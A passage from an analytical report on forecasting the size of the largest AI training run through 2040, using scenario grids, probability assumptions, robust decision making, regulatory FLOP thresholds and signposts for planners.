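4. The corner-to-corner range is 2.075 ÷ 1.569 = 1.32 times as wide as the 80% range. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the median, so the corners are 1.28 × 1.32 = 1.69 standard deviations out. A normal distribution has about 91% of its probability within that distance.

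Each set's extremes cover 80% of its own outcomes, but the grid's corners cover 91% of the combined outcomes because supply and the multiplier are rarely extreme together. The chance that both are above their 90th percentiles is only 1%. A run can also pass the top corner in other ways, such as a very high multiplier with ordinary supply, which brings the total chance of passing it to about 4.5%.

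Under these assumptions the median is 8.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, halfway between the extremes on a logarithmic scale, and the 80% range is 1.4 × 10²⁸ to 5.2 × 10²⁹. The same distribution gives a probability for any interval:

| Largest run in 2040 | Share of the 16 combinations | Probability under the lognormal assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²⁸ FLOP | 12.5% | 6% |
| 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ | 50% | 48% |
| 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ | 37.5% | 42% |
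| Above 10³⁰ | 0% | 4% |

The columns are fairly close, but their closeness doesn't confirm either one, because both come from the same extremes. They differ most at the ends, where counting gives zero probability to outcomes outside the grid.

### How correlation changes the range

If supply and allocation are correlated, the formula needs another term. With *a* and *b* as the two widths and ρ as the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

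**width² = a² + b² + 2ρab**

Here 2*ab* is 1.842. A correlation of +0.5 adds half of that, 0.921, to 2.463. The total is 3.384, and its square root is 1.840, a factor of about 69. A correlation of −0.5 subtracts 0.921 instead, which leaves 1.542. Its square root is 1.242, a factor of about 17.

| Correlation | Width of the 80% range | 80% range (FLOP) | Chance of a result within the grid's corners |
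|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6× | 3.5 × 10²⁸ to 2.1 × 10²⁹ | Over 99% |
| −0.5 | 17× | 2.1 × 10²⁸ to 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 97% |
| 0 | 37× | 1.4 × 10²⁸ to 5.2 × 10²⁹ | 91% |
| +0.5 | 69× | 1.0 × 10²⁸ to 7.1 × 10²⁹ | 85% |
| +1 | 120× | 7.8 × 10²⁷ to 9.4 × 10²⁹ | 80% |

The correlation would be positive if labs served users first in a shortage and negative if they pooled their chips. The evidence doesn't show which effect is stronger, and because of that uncertainty alone, the 80% range could span anywhere from about 17-fold to 69-fold.

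The percentile assumption matters even more. With independent quantities, it changes the results as follows:

| The extremes of each set are the | Chance of a result within the grid's corners | Width of the 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5th and 95th percentiles | 97% | 17× |
| 10th and 90th | 91% | 37× |
| 20th and 80th | 73% | 250× |
| 25th and 75th | 63% | Nearly 1,000× |

Past scenario sets give some reason to take the wider ranges seriously. A study of carbon dioxide emissions found that earlier scenarios could miss as much as 40% of a probabilistic projection, according to innovations report's *Overconfidence leads to bias in climate change estimations*. If the compute grid missed 40% of possible outcomes, the 80% range would be about 1,400-fold wide, from 2.3 × 10²⁷ to 3.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The upper end is hard to believe, because one run would take a fifth of the base case's usable compute.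 The lower end is much easier to believe, because it is less than five times Grok 4's training compute. The distribution is therefore probably asymmetrical, with more room for surprises below the grid than above it.

### What Monte Carlo simulation adds and what it can hide

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the author gives every uncertain input a probability distribution instead of a few fixed values, and the percentiles of the simulated results form the range. *Model State* lists such projections, with confidence bands, among the parts of the project not yet built.

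A simulation would improve on the grid by covering values between the scenarios and giving the chance of passing any threshold. Its author would also have to choose a correlation, which the grid leaves unstated. And it would handle the supply model's minimum correctly, which neither the base case nor the lognormal formula does. Suppose four ceilings are each equally likely to be 80 million or 120 million chips, independently of one another. A base case would use the middle estimate for every ceiling and put the stock at 100 million. But at least one ceiling will be at 80 million in fifteen cases out of sixteen, so the average stock is only 82.5 million.

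The weak point is the inputs. Epoch AI's simulation of training costs is a good example because its assumptions are published. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses lognormal distributions for the price of a chip-hour and the fraction of peak speed a run achieves, and treats the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles. By the rule in step 3, the 80% range for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is about $15 million to $45 million, a factor of 3, whereas the costs at the extremes of both inputs differ by a factor of almost 5.

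Denain and Wu also drew one price and one efficiency per round and applied both to all the models, reasoning that these are mostly market conditions. Sharing the draws correlates the errors across models. If each model had its own draws, the errors would partly cancel out, and the total cost of ten equally large runs would have an 80% range of about 1.4-fold instead of 3-fold.

The article also gives two different efficiency ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The middles of these ranges differ threefold, and so would the estimated cost of that part of the training. The final percentages would look equally precise with either range, and only a reader who compared the text with the appendix would notice the discrepancy.

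A Monte Carlo version of the compute grid would have a worse problem, because it would need a probability distribution for concentration, the input that widens the grid most. With no data to fit, its author would probably use the 3% and 15% from the existing scenarios as percentiles. The chart would then show a smooth curve with shaded bands, but not the two unsourced numbers behind it. Running more draws wouldn't correct a wrong input. It would only reduce the random error, which at 50,000 draws is about 0.1 percentage points for a 10% probability.

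Leaving out an uncertain input makes extreme results look too unlikely. In the study by Sarofim and colleagues, the chance of exceeding the high scenario's emissions in 2100 was about 3 in 10,000. The chance of exceeding the corresponding forcing was more than fifteen times higher, mainly because forcing also depends on uncertain feedbacks in the carbon cycle and methane. A compute simulation that varied chips and money but kept utilisation fixed would understate the probability of extremes for the same reason. Analysts can also put probability distributions on the distributions themselves, but *Global-Change Scenarios* doubts that this achieves more than the advice to make every range wider than seems necessary.

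*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between probability as a claim about the world and probability as a summary of many model runs, for which any number of weightings may be reasonable. A smooth curve makes the two easy to confuse. The paper warns of "misplaced concreteness", people's tendency to read any distribution as the true likelihood of future events. The 37-fold range above only summarises eight assumed scenarios, as does any Monte Carlo result built on them.

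### The dispute over probabilities for scenarios

Climate researchers have argued since 2001 about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. That May, Schneider argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that combating global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic was the lead author of the IPCC's scenarios, which had no probabilities.

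Schneider's side argues on practical grounds that planners who have to weigh a cost against a risk need to know the size of the risk, and that if the experts don't give a probability, users will make one up. NASA Earth Observatory quotes the climate researcher Klaus Keller as saying that without stated probabilities "people are left to guess".

Deep uncertainty supports Grubler and Nakicenovic's position. Lempert and colleagues define it as a situation where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or the values for ranking outcomes. They expect expert probabilities to be most credible to decision-makers when they fit the decision-makers' existing values and priorities. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues defend climate storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how events could unfold, partly because they guard against false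 precision.

Compute forecasts have this problem too. The grid and Sharma's trend-based scenarios differ on whether growth slows, and the nearest ends of their 2035 ranges are 58-fold apart. Weighting the two approaches equally would produce a distribution with two humps and a median in the gap between them, at a size that is unlikely under either approach. Reporting the two results separately would be more informative.

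A different objection to scenarios without probabilities is that they make people overconfident. A detailed story is easier to picture than a vague one, so people tend to judge it more probable, even though every added detail makes it less likely. The story also makes it harder for them to think of other ways to reach the same outcome. The capex-rich training race, for example, combines plentiful money with high values for training share, labs' share, concentration and contiguity. If each of these five conditions had a one-in-four chance and they were independent, all five would occur together about one time in a thousand. But a run of 9.38 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the scenario's result, is more likely than that, because other combinations reach it too. With base-case supply and the other race values unchanged, a concentration of 26% would be enough to produce a run of that size.

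Long-range forecasts support the charge of overconfidence. Morgan shows that past forecasts of US energy use did badly. Morgan also shows that a US government agency projected earlier and earlier years for China to overtake the US in energy use, and China did so even sooner. Scenarios don't fully avoid this problem, since most are variations on what their authors already expect. Probabilities wouldn't necessarily help, because experts are also overconfident when they give them.

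*Global-Change Scenarios* sets out four objections to probabilities and replies to each. They apply to compute with varying force:

- **Vague boundaries.** If a scenario is a story about high growth and low globalisation, nobody can say exactly which futures count as that scenario. This hardly applies to the largest training run, which is a single number. The report considers the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario's main output is one quantity. The allocation scenarios are vaguer, since there is no clear point at which base allocation becomes a training race.
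- **Self-defeating forecasts.** A forecast can change the behaviour it describes. The report doubts that this matters for global emissions, which would need a very strong influence on very many people. It is a greater concern for the largest training run, because a few companies decide its size and could react to forecasts of what their rivals will do.
- **Judgement belongs to users.** The report accepts this for a small group of expert users, but when the users are numerous and varied, it thinks the developers usually know more and should share their judgement. With compute, the best-informed people are in neither group. The labs know their own concentration and mostly don't publish it.
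- **The future is unknowable.** The report replies that researchers already make probabilistic projections of population and economic growth, though they do less well with technological innovation. Chip supply over the next few years is closer to the predictable end, thanks to long construction times and published sales. How much of its compute a company will put into one model in 2040 is closer to the other end.

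These points favour attaching probabilities to near-term supply forecasts, which can be checked within a year or two, and presenting the 2040 allocation multiplier as a set of assumptions. Where a number seems too precise, the report suggests phrases such as "more likely" or "roughly equal", which would give readers more information than four scenarios with no indication of likelihood.

### When people read an extreme scenario as a forecast

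The high forcing scenario from 2007, later known as RCP8.5, shows how a scenario without a stated probability can be misread. Its developers meant it as a very high case, but many researchers and journalists treated it as "business as usual", the future without new climate policy. In *Emissions*, a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked both groups to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

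Others disagreed about how much this mattered. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, called the scenario "neither problematic nor misleading". They had argued earlier that it matched cumulative emissions to date, and critics answered that, by the same method, two lower scenarios fitted near-term emissions much better. Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, a post on the blog RealClimate, didn't object to dropping the phrase "business as usual" but didn't consider the change very substantive.

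By 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues had judged the high scenario's emissions implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends. Their paper, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, describes the next generation of official climate scenarios. It defines a plausible scenario as one whose likelihood is not negligible, which is a much weaker claim than being likely. It also acknowledges that plausibility is subjective and that the future could fall outside its range.

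*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) reports that the US president presented the retirement of the RCP8.5 climate scenario as an admission that the old projections were wrong. RealClimate (2026) replied that researchers had planned the new set of scenarios for years and that each round of modelling gets its own. Both sides have a point. The old scenario was not a forecast, so retiring it doesn't show that a forecast was wrong. But Hausfather considered it "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often read the scenario as business as usual, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

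The names of compute scenarios can also make them sound likely. Sharma's "Current" scenario sounds like a continuation of the present, yet its 2035 run would need five times as much usable compute as the whole world has in the base case. The name "Base" in the project's grid has a similar effect. A better label would state the assumption, for example "3.51× a year without a slowdown".

A scenario that is unlikely by one date can still be useful, because the same outcome may become more likely later. Sarofim and colleagues kept the 8.5-watt level partly because the chance of reaching it rises from 0.5% in 2100 to about 7% by 2150. Similarly, if compute kept growing at its post-2030 rate of 11% a year, the base combination would reach the highest 2040 result in the grid around 2065.

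### What no combination in the grid contains

The probabilities above all assume that the future resembles one of the project's scenarios or something between them. None of the eight includes any of the following:

- **Regulation or an agreed slowdown.** A legal limit of 10²⁷ FLOP per run would be about an eighth of the lowest result for 2040. Labs could keep using all their chips for smaller runs and for serving customers, so supply might hardly change. With base-case supply, the multiplier would be at most 0.006%, a twentieth of the lowest in the grid.
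- **War or a sudden loss of supply.** Usable compute grows in all four supply scenarios, even when chips are scarce. If a war stopped deliveries for two years, up to two-fifths of the world's chips would retire without replacement, given a five-year lifetime.
- **A new type of hardware.** The base case has power per H100-equivalent falling 2.8-fold by 2040. A different kind of chip could improve on that by far more, and it could also raise the number of H100-equivalents that factories produce. This is the only event on the list that would clearly raise the results.
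- **A collapse in investment.** Yearly capex never falls in the base case, and the model would handle a crash badly. The money ceiling depends on cumulative spending, which can't fall, so the ceiling would stay level, or rise as chips got cheaper, even if investment stopped. Users would have to lower the shipment figures by hand.

Even a modest chance of such events widens the range. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of them happens by 2040 and makes the largest run ten times smaller, and that otherwise the lognormal distribution for independent supply and allocation holds. The 10th percentile then falls from 1.4 × 10²⁸ to 5.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, below every combination in the grid, while the 90th percentile falls only from 5.2 × 10²⁹ to 4.4 × 10²⁹. The 80% range doubles from 37-fold to about 76-fold, mostly because the lower end falls. The 20% and the factor of ten are invented, but readers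 can repeat the calculation with their own figures.

No list of possible events can be complete. The IPCC's report on its emissions scenarios calls omissions due to lack of knowledge "completeness uncertainties" and says they are impossible in principle to quantify. Adding a scenario for each known event can also mislead users. *Global-Change Scenarios* warns that they may give a vivid scenario too much weight because it is in the set, and pay less attention to events the developers left out. It suggests moving every scenario further out, instead of adding one for a single shock, when many shocks are possible but each is unlikely. For compute, most of that movement should be downwards.

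## Planning compute with a range instead of one forecast

A planner with sixteen possible sizes for the largest training run, and no agreed probabilities for them, can still make good decisions. Starting from the decision is easier than starting from the range. The planner names the quantity that the decision depends on, then looks for which of the sixteen combinations would make a different choice better. If the same choice is best in all of them, the width of the range doesn't matter for that decision.

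Different decisions depend on different quantities. A regulator may need to know the size of the largest run, or the number of runs above some size. A company buying compute needs to estimate its own future demand, which the grid doesn't contain.

### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed robust decision making for long-term decisions under deep uncertainty. A conventional analysis picks the option that does best for one set of assumptions about the future. Robust decision making looks for an option that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. The usual yardstick is regret:

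**regret of an option in one future = result of the best option in that future − result of the chosen option**

If the best choice would have earned $14 million and the chosen one earns $10 million, the regret is $4 million. A robust option has small regret in most futures, ideally by the standards of everyone involved in the decision.

The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. List the options, the uncertainties, the measures of success and a model that connects them.
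2. Run every option through a large number of futures, from hundreds to millions.
3. Search for futures in which a promising option does badly.
4. Change the option, often by making it adjustable later, and test it again.

In their own example, on global sustainable development, no fixed strategy was robust. They also consider it worse to leave out an important future than to include an implausible one, because analysts can remove the implausible one later. By that standard, sixteen combinations built from eight scenarios are a very small test. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still presents the method as a way to make better decisions without better predictions.

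Step 3 has a tool of its own, scenario discovery, which Bryant and Lempert described in a 2010 article. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, explains that a "scenario" here means a region of the inputs in which a policy performs poorly. An algorithm repeatedly trims slices off the data until it has a box, such as "growth above 0.5 and efficiency below 0.4", that contains mostly failures. Bryant judges a set of boxes by three measures:

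- coverage, the fraction of all failures that the boxes contain
- density, the fraction of the cases in the boxes that are failures
- interpretability, which falls as the boxes need more conditions to describe them

Coverage and density trade off against each other. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* reworks the data from the 2010 article, which has nine uncertain inputs and 882 model runs, 89 of them cases of interest. A box with six conditions contained only cases of interest, but it captured just 51% of them. A box with three conditions, on biomass supply, biomass price and the responsiveness of demand, had 76% coverage and 72% density, compared with the 10% density of a random selection of runs. The algorithm couldn't find a second useful box for the remaining 21 cases.

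### A reporting threshold for 2030

Suppose a regulator is writing a rule now that will require developers to report any training run above a fixed size in 2030. To hear about at least the largest run, the regulator needs to set the threshold below that run's size. This table uses the figures in *Allocation Layer* to count the combinations in which the largest run of 2030 exceeds a given threshold. The last two columns repeat the count after dividing every figure by 10 or by 30.

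| Threshold (FLOP) | As published | If every level is 10 times too high | If every level is 30 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 10²⁷ | 16 | 14 | 6 |
| 10²⁸ | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 × 10²⁸ | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁹ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the published figures for 2030, a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP misses the largest run only in combinations that pair heavy inference with scarce chips or scarce data-centre space. But the project's base combination was about 9 times too high for 2025, and about 30 times too high for 2026 if the frontier was near 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the 2030 figures are even 10 times too high, the threshold misses the largest run in fifteen combinations.

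Assuming a thirtyfold error in 2030 is probably too pessimistic, because it would put the base combination's run at 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only 1.6 times the size of Grok 4 from 2025. A tenfold error would still allow growth of 37% a year from Grok 4. The regulator doesn't need to decide how large the error will be, because a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers the largest run in every column. A threshold of 10²⁷ is safe only for someone confident that the error will shrink.

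The conflict between the project's two sets of supply totals for 2030 matters less. Using the lower totals from *Supply Capacity Model* reduces the published count for 10²⁸ from 14 to 11. The count for 10²⁹ stays at 1, and two results are almost exactly 3 × 10²⁸.

Scenario discovery is easy to do by hand on a grid this small. All four training-race combinations exceed 3 × 10²⁸, so "a training race" has a density of 100% and a coverage of 67%. "Plentiful money" has a density of 75% and a coverage of 50%. Together they contain all six combinations that exceed 3 × 10²⁸ and one that doesn't, plentiful money with heavy inference. A regulator considering a threshold of 3 × 10²⁸ can therefore ask how likely a race or a spending boom is, and ignore the details of chips and power.

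### How many models a threshold would cover

A low compute threshold will cover the largest training run, but also many smaller ones. The scenario grid doesn't show how many models would exceed a threshold, so a regulator who has to hire staff needs a separate forecast of that number.

Kumar and Manning start from the world's compute, as the grid does. They expect compute for AI to grow about 4.1× a year, an average that gives one estimate of 3.4× three times the weight of the historical 6.3×. They divide the training portion among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took roughly 90% of it. Repeating the calculation 1,000 times with different inputs gave these cumulative counts, with 90% intervals in brackets:

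| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10²⁸ | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

They tested the method by "predicting" 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their intervals. They call this considerable evidence that the new intervals will hold, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the model to data that included those years.

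Epoch AI's model-count tool works in the other direction. It projects the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, then spreads a projected number of models below it. Three of its six inputs differ between scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
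| Models above a tenth of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| **Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030** | **61** | **235** | **528** |
| First model above 10²⁸ FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

The scenarios don't deserve equal weight. Epoch AI calls the aggressive one plausible but unlikely. It estimated that all the projected training in 2030 would need about 50 gigawatts in the median scenario and 700 in the aggressive one, while it expected the world's AI data centres to have about 100 gigawatts in total. It had already cut the cost of the largest cluster in both scenarios because earlier versions needed too much power.

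Epoch AI's median forecast for the end of 2027 is about 80 models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kumar and Manning's is 47, with an interval from 27 to 81. The two forecasts aren't independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. That database misses many models far below the frontier, so Epoch AI warns that the true number could be four or more times higher at low thresholds. At 10²⁶ FLOP, nearer the frontier, both forecasts may instead be too high, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less compute than that.

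For staffing, the number of new models each year matters more than the total. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies 48 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028, and their high case implies 105, so a regulator who hires for the median could face twice the work. The number of models a law covers may also differ from these counts, because a model available only in China might fall outside a European rule, and a company that modifies someone else's model might fall inside it.

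Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one covering any model trained in the next three months that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest existing model. They estimate that this would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with intervals from about 6 to 35. Such a rule covers the largest run in all sixteen combinations, even if their overall level is wrong, which makes it the most robust of the options here. However, the regulator has to know the size of the largest run, which developers mostly keep secret. The regulator could get that number by requiring simple reporting above a low fixed threshold, then use the moving threshold to decide who faces heavier duties.

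### Buying compute for an uncertain need

A company that signs a long contract for compute faces a similar problem, in which mistakes cost money. In this invented example, it can contract for 1, 2 or 4 units, and it will need 1, 2 or 4. Each missing unit costs it 3 in lost business, and each unused unit costs 1. Buying exactly what it needs costs nothing extra, so the figures below are also the regrets.

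| | Need 1 | Need 2 | Need 4 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Buy 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Buy 4** | 3 | 2 | 0 | **3** |

Buying 4 units gives the smallest worst-case regret. If a missing unit costs only 1, the same as an unused one, the worst-case regrets are 3, 2 and 3, and buying 2 is best. The best choice switches from 2 units to 4 when a missing unit costs more than 1.5 times as much as an unused one. The buyer can estimate that ratio from its own business, which is much easier than forecasting the world's compute.

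The standard objection to this rule is that it ignores probabilities. Suppose the company is 90% sure that it will need 1 unit, with an 8% chance of needing 2 and a 2% chance of needing 4. At the original costs, buying 1 unit loses 0.42 on average and buying 4 loses 2.86. The rule still leads to buying 4, because it depends only on the worst case.

The rule's recommendation also depends on which futures are listed. Adding a need of 8 units, and the option to buy 8, raises the recommendation from 4 to 8, however unlikely that need is. If a buyer applied this rule to the compute grid, the capex-rich training race would determine the decision just because the project included it.

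Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, and that group members can manipulate it by misstating how likely they think each future is. They therefore look for options with small regret in many futures instead of applying the rule mechanically. They then describe the futures in which the chosen option does badly, so that people can decide whether to accept the risk. They also note that some people, such as entrepreneurs who will risk a lot for a small chance of great wealth, have good reason to reject such caution. A lab that believes the winner of a race takes nearly everything may think the same way.

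Probabilities become more useful at the end of such an analysis, when only a few matter. In the example, with a missing unit costing 3 and an unused one 1, the choice that costs least on average is:

- 1 unit if the chance of needing only 1 is above 75%
- 4 units if the chance of needing 4 is above 25%
- 2 units otherwise

The buyer doesn't need a full distribution, only a view on which side of 25% or 75% one probability falls.

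An option to expand later can do better than any fixed purchase. Suppose the company contracts for 2 units and pays a fee of 0.5 for the right to add 2 more at a premium of 0.5 each. Its regret is then 1.5 if it needs 1 unit, 0.5 if it needs 2, and 1.5 if it needs 4. The maximum regret is half what it would be if the company bought 4 units at the start, and the option would be worth having at any fee below 2.

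The option only works if the seller delivers. Demand for extra units is likely to be highest when chips are scarce, which is also when a seller is most tempted not to deliver. If the 2 extra units never arrive, the company is 2 short and has still paid the fee, so its regret is 6.5, more than twice the worst case from buying 4. An option on existing, reserved capacity is therefore worth much more than a promise of future chips, particularly for a buyer who takes the chip-constrained scenario seriously.

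### Signposts

Adaptive plans need something to react to. Lempert and colleagues describe signposts, observations that warn planners to change course, as part of a planning method that the US Army has used. For the compute grid, five kinds of data would help to tell the combinations apart:

| Signpost | A high reading favours | A low reading favours |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies' spending plans | Capex-rich supply | Base supply, or less |
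| Output of advanced packaging and memory | Base or capex-rich supply | Chip-constrained supply |
| Share of compute used for inference | Inference-heavy allocation | Training race |
| Leading labs' share of the world's compute | Slightly larger runs in every scenario | Slightly smaller runs |
| Largest known training run | A training race, or a smaller correction to all sixteen levels | A larger downward correction |

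**Spending plans.** AI capex would need to grow only 11% a year from its 2026 rate of nearly $1 trillion to reach the base case's $1.5 trillion in 2030. If companies announce much faster growth for 2027 and 2028, the base case is too low. Planners should compare spending with the number of chips delivered, because in a shortage some of the money only pays for higher prices.

A slowdown in packaging and memory output would show up before a slowdown in chip sales. So far there is little sign of one. If the operating stock keeps growing 2.6× a year, the latest rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it will pass the chip-constrained scenario's 2030 level of about 45 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2027, and the base case's 118 million in the first half of 2028. The chip-constrained scenario's 2030 level can be right only if growth nearly stops soon, for example because of a war.

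Inference's share of OpenAI's compute spending doubled from 2024 to 2025. Further rises would favour the inference-heavy column, but the figure is getting harder to interpret. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has been doubling roughly every month. That compute runs finished models, so it might be counted as inference, but its purpose is research. A planner would need to know who is using the chips as well as what the chips are doing. The compute-allocation figures that Anthropic has proposed to publish could help.

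Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole in 2025, and that five large technology companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year, up from 63% in early 2024. But the labs' share of the world's compute has little effect on the size of the largest training run. The fraction of a lab's training compute that goes to its largest run would be more useful to know, and nobody publishes it. If a lab disclosed the size of its largest run and its total training compute, that would narrow the range more than any of the other signposts.

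The **largest known run** is the best check on the level of the whole grid. If a developer disclosed a run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2027, the base combination would be about 9 times too high for that year, and a tenfold correction for 2030 would look reasonable. Another year in which no run is thought to exceed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would suggest the thirtyfold correction instead. A lack of disclosures is weak evidence either way.

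The size of the largest data centre gives an early indication of how large a run a lab could do. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 3.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice what Colossus 2 has. Epoch AI has found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that continues, one site will be big enough for such a run in the second half of 2027, for one of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2028, and for one of 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2029. The hardware for the highest result in the 2030 grid may well exist in time, but judging by the past two years, a lab may not be willing to use its largest site for one model for three months.

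### What a range of compute leaves open about capability

Many people want a compute forecast so they can predict how capable AI will be. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links the two. It measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. An agent's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the agent completes with 50% success. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

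Their argument has four steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for how good the algorithms are.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Ideas get harder to find, so in the long run algorithms improve at a steady rate only if compute for experiments keeps growing.
3. The growth of the time horizon therefore depends on the growth of both kinds of compute:

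   **growth of time horizon = *k* × (growth of training compute + *r* × growth of experiment compute)**

Here *k* is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, and *r* is how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. Compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so *k* must be constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

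Whitfill and colleagues tested step 4 on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in size. The relationship between compute and time horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families. It flattened somewhat for the largest models, though less after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. They don't consider this decisive and note that other theories would predict the same pattern.

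They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

The same rule can be applied to the grid, but the result depends on which compute figure is used. The theory counts all compute used for training and experiments, not just the largest run. In the base combination, that total grows 22% a year in the 2030s, while the largest run grows 11%. At OpenAI, compute and the time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate. If that held for the whole world, the time horizon would double every 3.5 years in the 2030s based on total research compute, or every 6.5 years based on the largest run. Both are far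 slower than doubling every seven months. If the theory is right, forecasts based on the size of the largest run will underestimate progress.

The theory could also be wrong in a more important way, because it assumes that compute, not the number or skill of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. That rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable, and the rapid growth in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents makes the question more pressing than it was in 2025. Spending on agents doesn't show how much they speed up research, but a planner shouldn't treat slow compute growth as a guarantee of slow progress.

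Algorithms add a lot of uncertainty even without such an acceleration. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by between 1.8 and 5.3 each year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5. Over four years, the low and high estimates compound to about 10× and 790×, a 75-fold difference. So even if a planner knew the exact size of the largest run in 2030, its effective compute would still be uncertain by more than the 27-fold range of the whole 2030 grid.

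The regulator's FLOP threshold would have to fall by a factor of about 3.5 each year to keep covering models of the same capability, but rise with the frontier to keep covering the same number of models. No threshold can do both, so the regulator has to choose one or use compute only to decide which models to test directly.

### What a reported range should state

A range of future compute is much more useful if its author states the following. The examples are for the grid's 2030 figures.

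- **Quantity, year and unit:** the largest single training run in 2030, in 16-bit FLOP.
- **Ends of the range and where they come from:** 5.6 × 10²⁷ with scarce data-centre space and heavy inference, and 1.53 × 10²⁹ with plentiful money and a training race.
- **Probability, if any:** none, because nobody has weighted the sixteen combinations.
- **Starting point compared with the record:** about 9 times too high for 2025 and perhaps 30 times for 2026.
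- **Inputs with no source:** all the allocation shares, above all concentration.
- **Links left out:** supply doesn't affect allocation, and revenue doesn't affect later supply.
- **Events left out:** regulation, war, a collapse in investment and new kinds of hardware.
- **Evidence that would change it:** for example, a disclosed run above 10²⁸ FLOP before 2029, or a fall in chip shipments.
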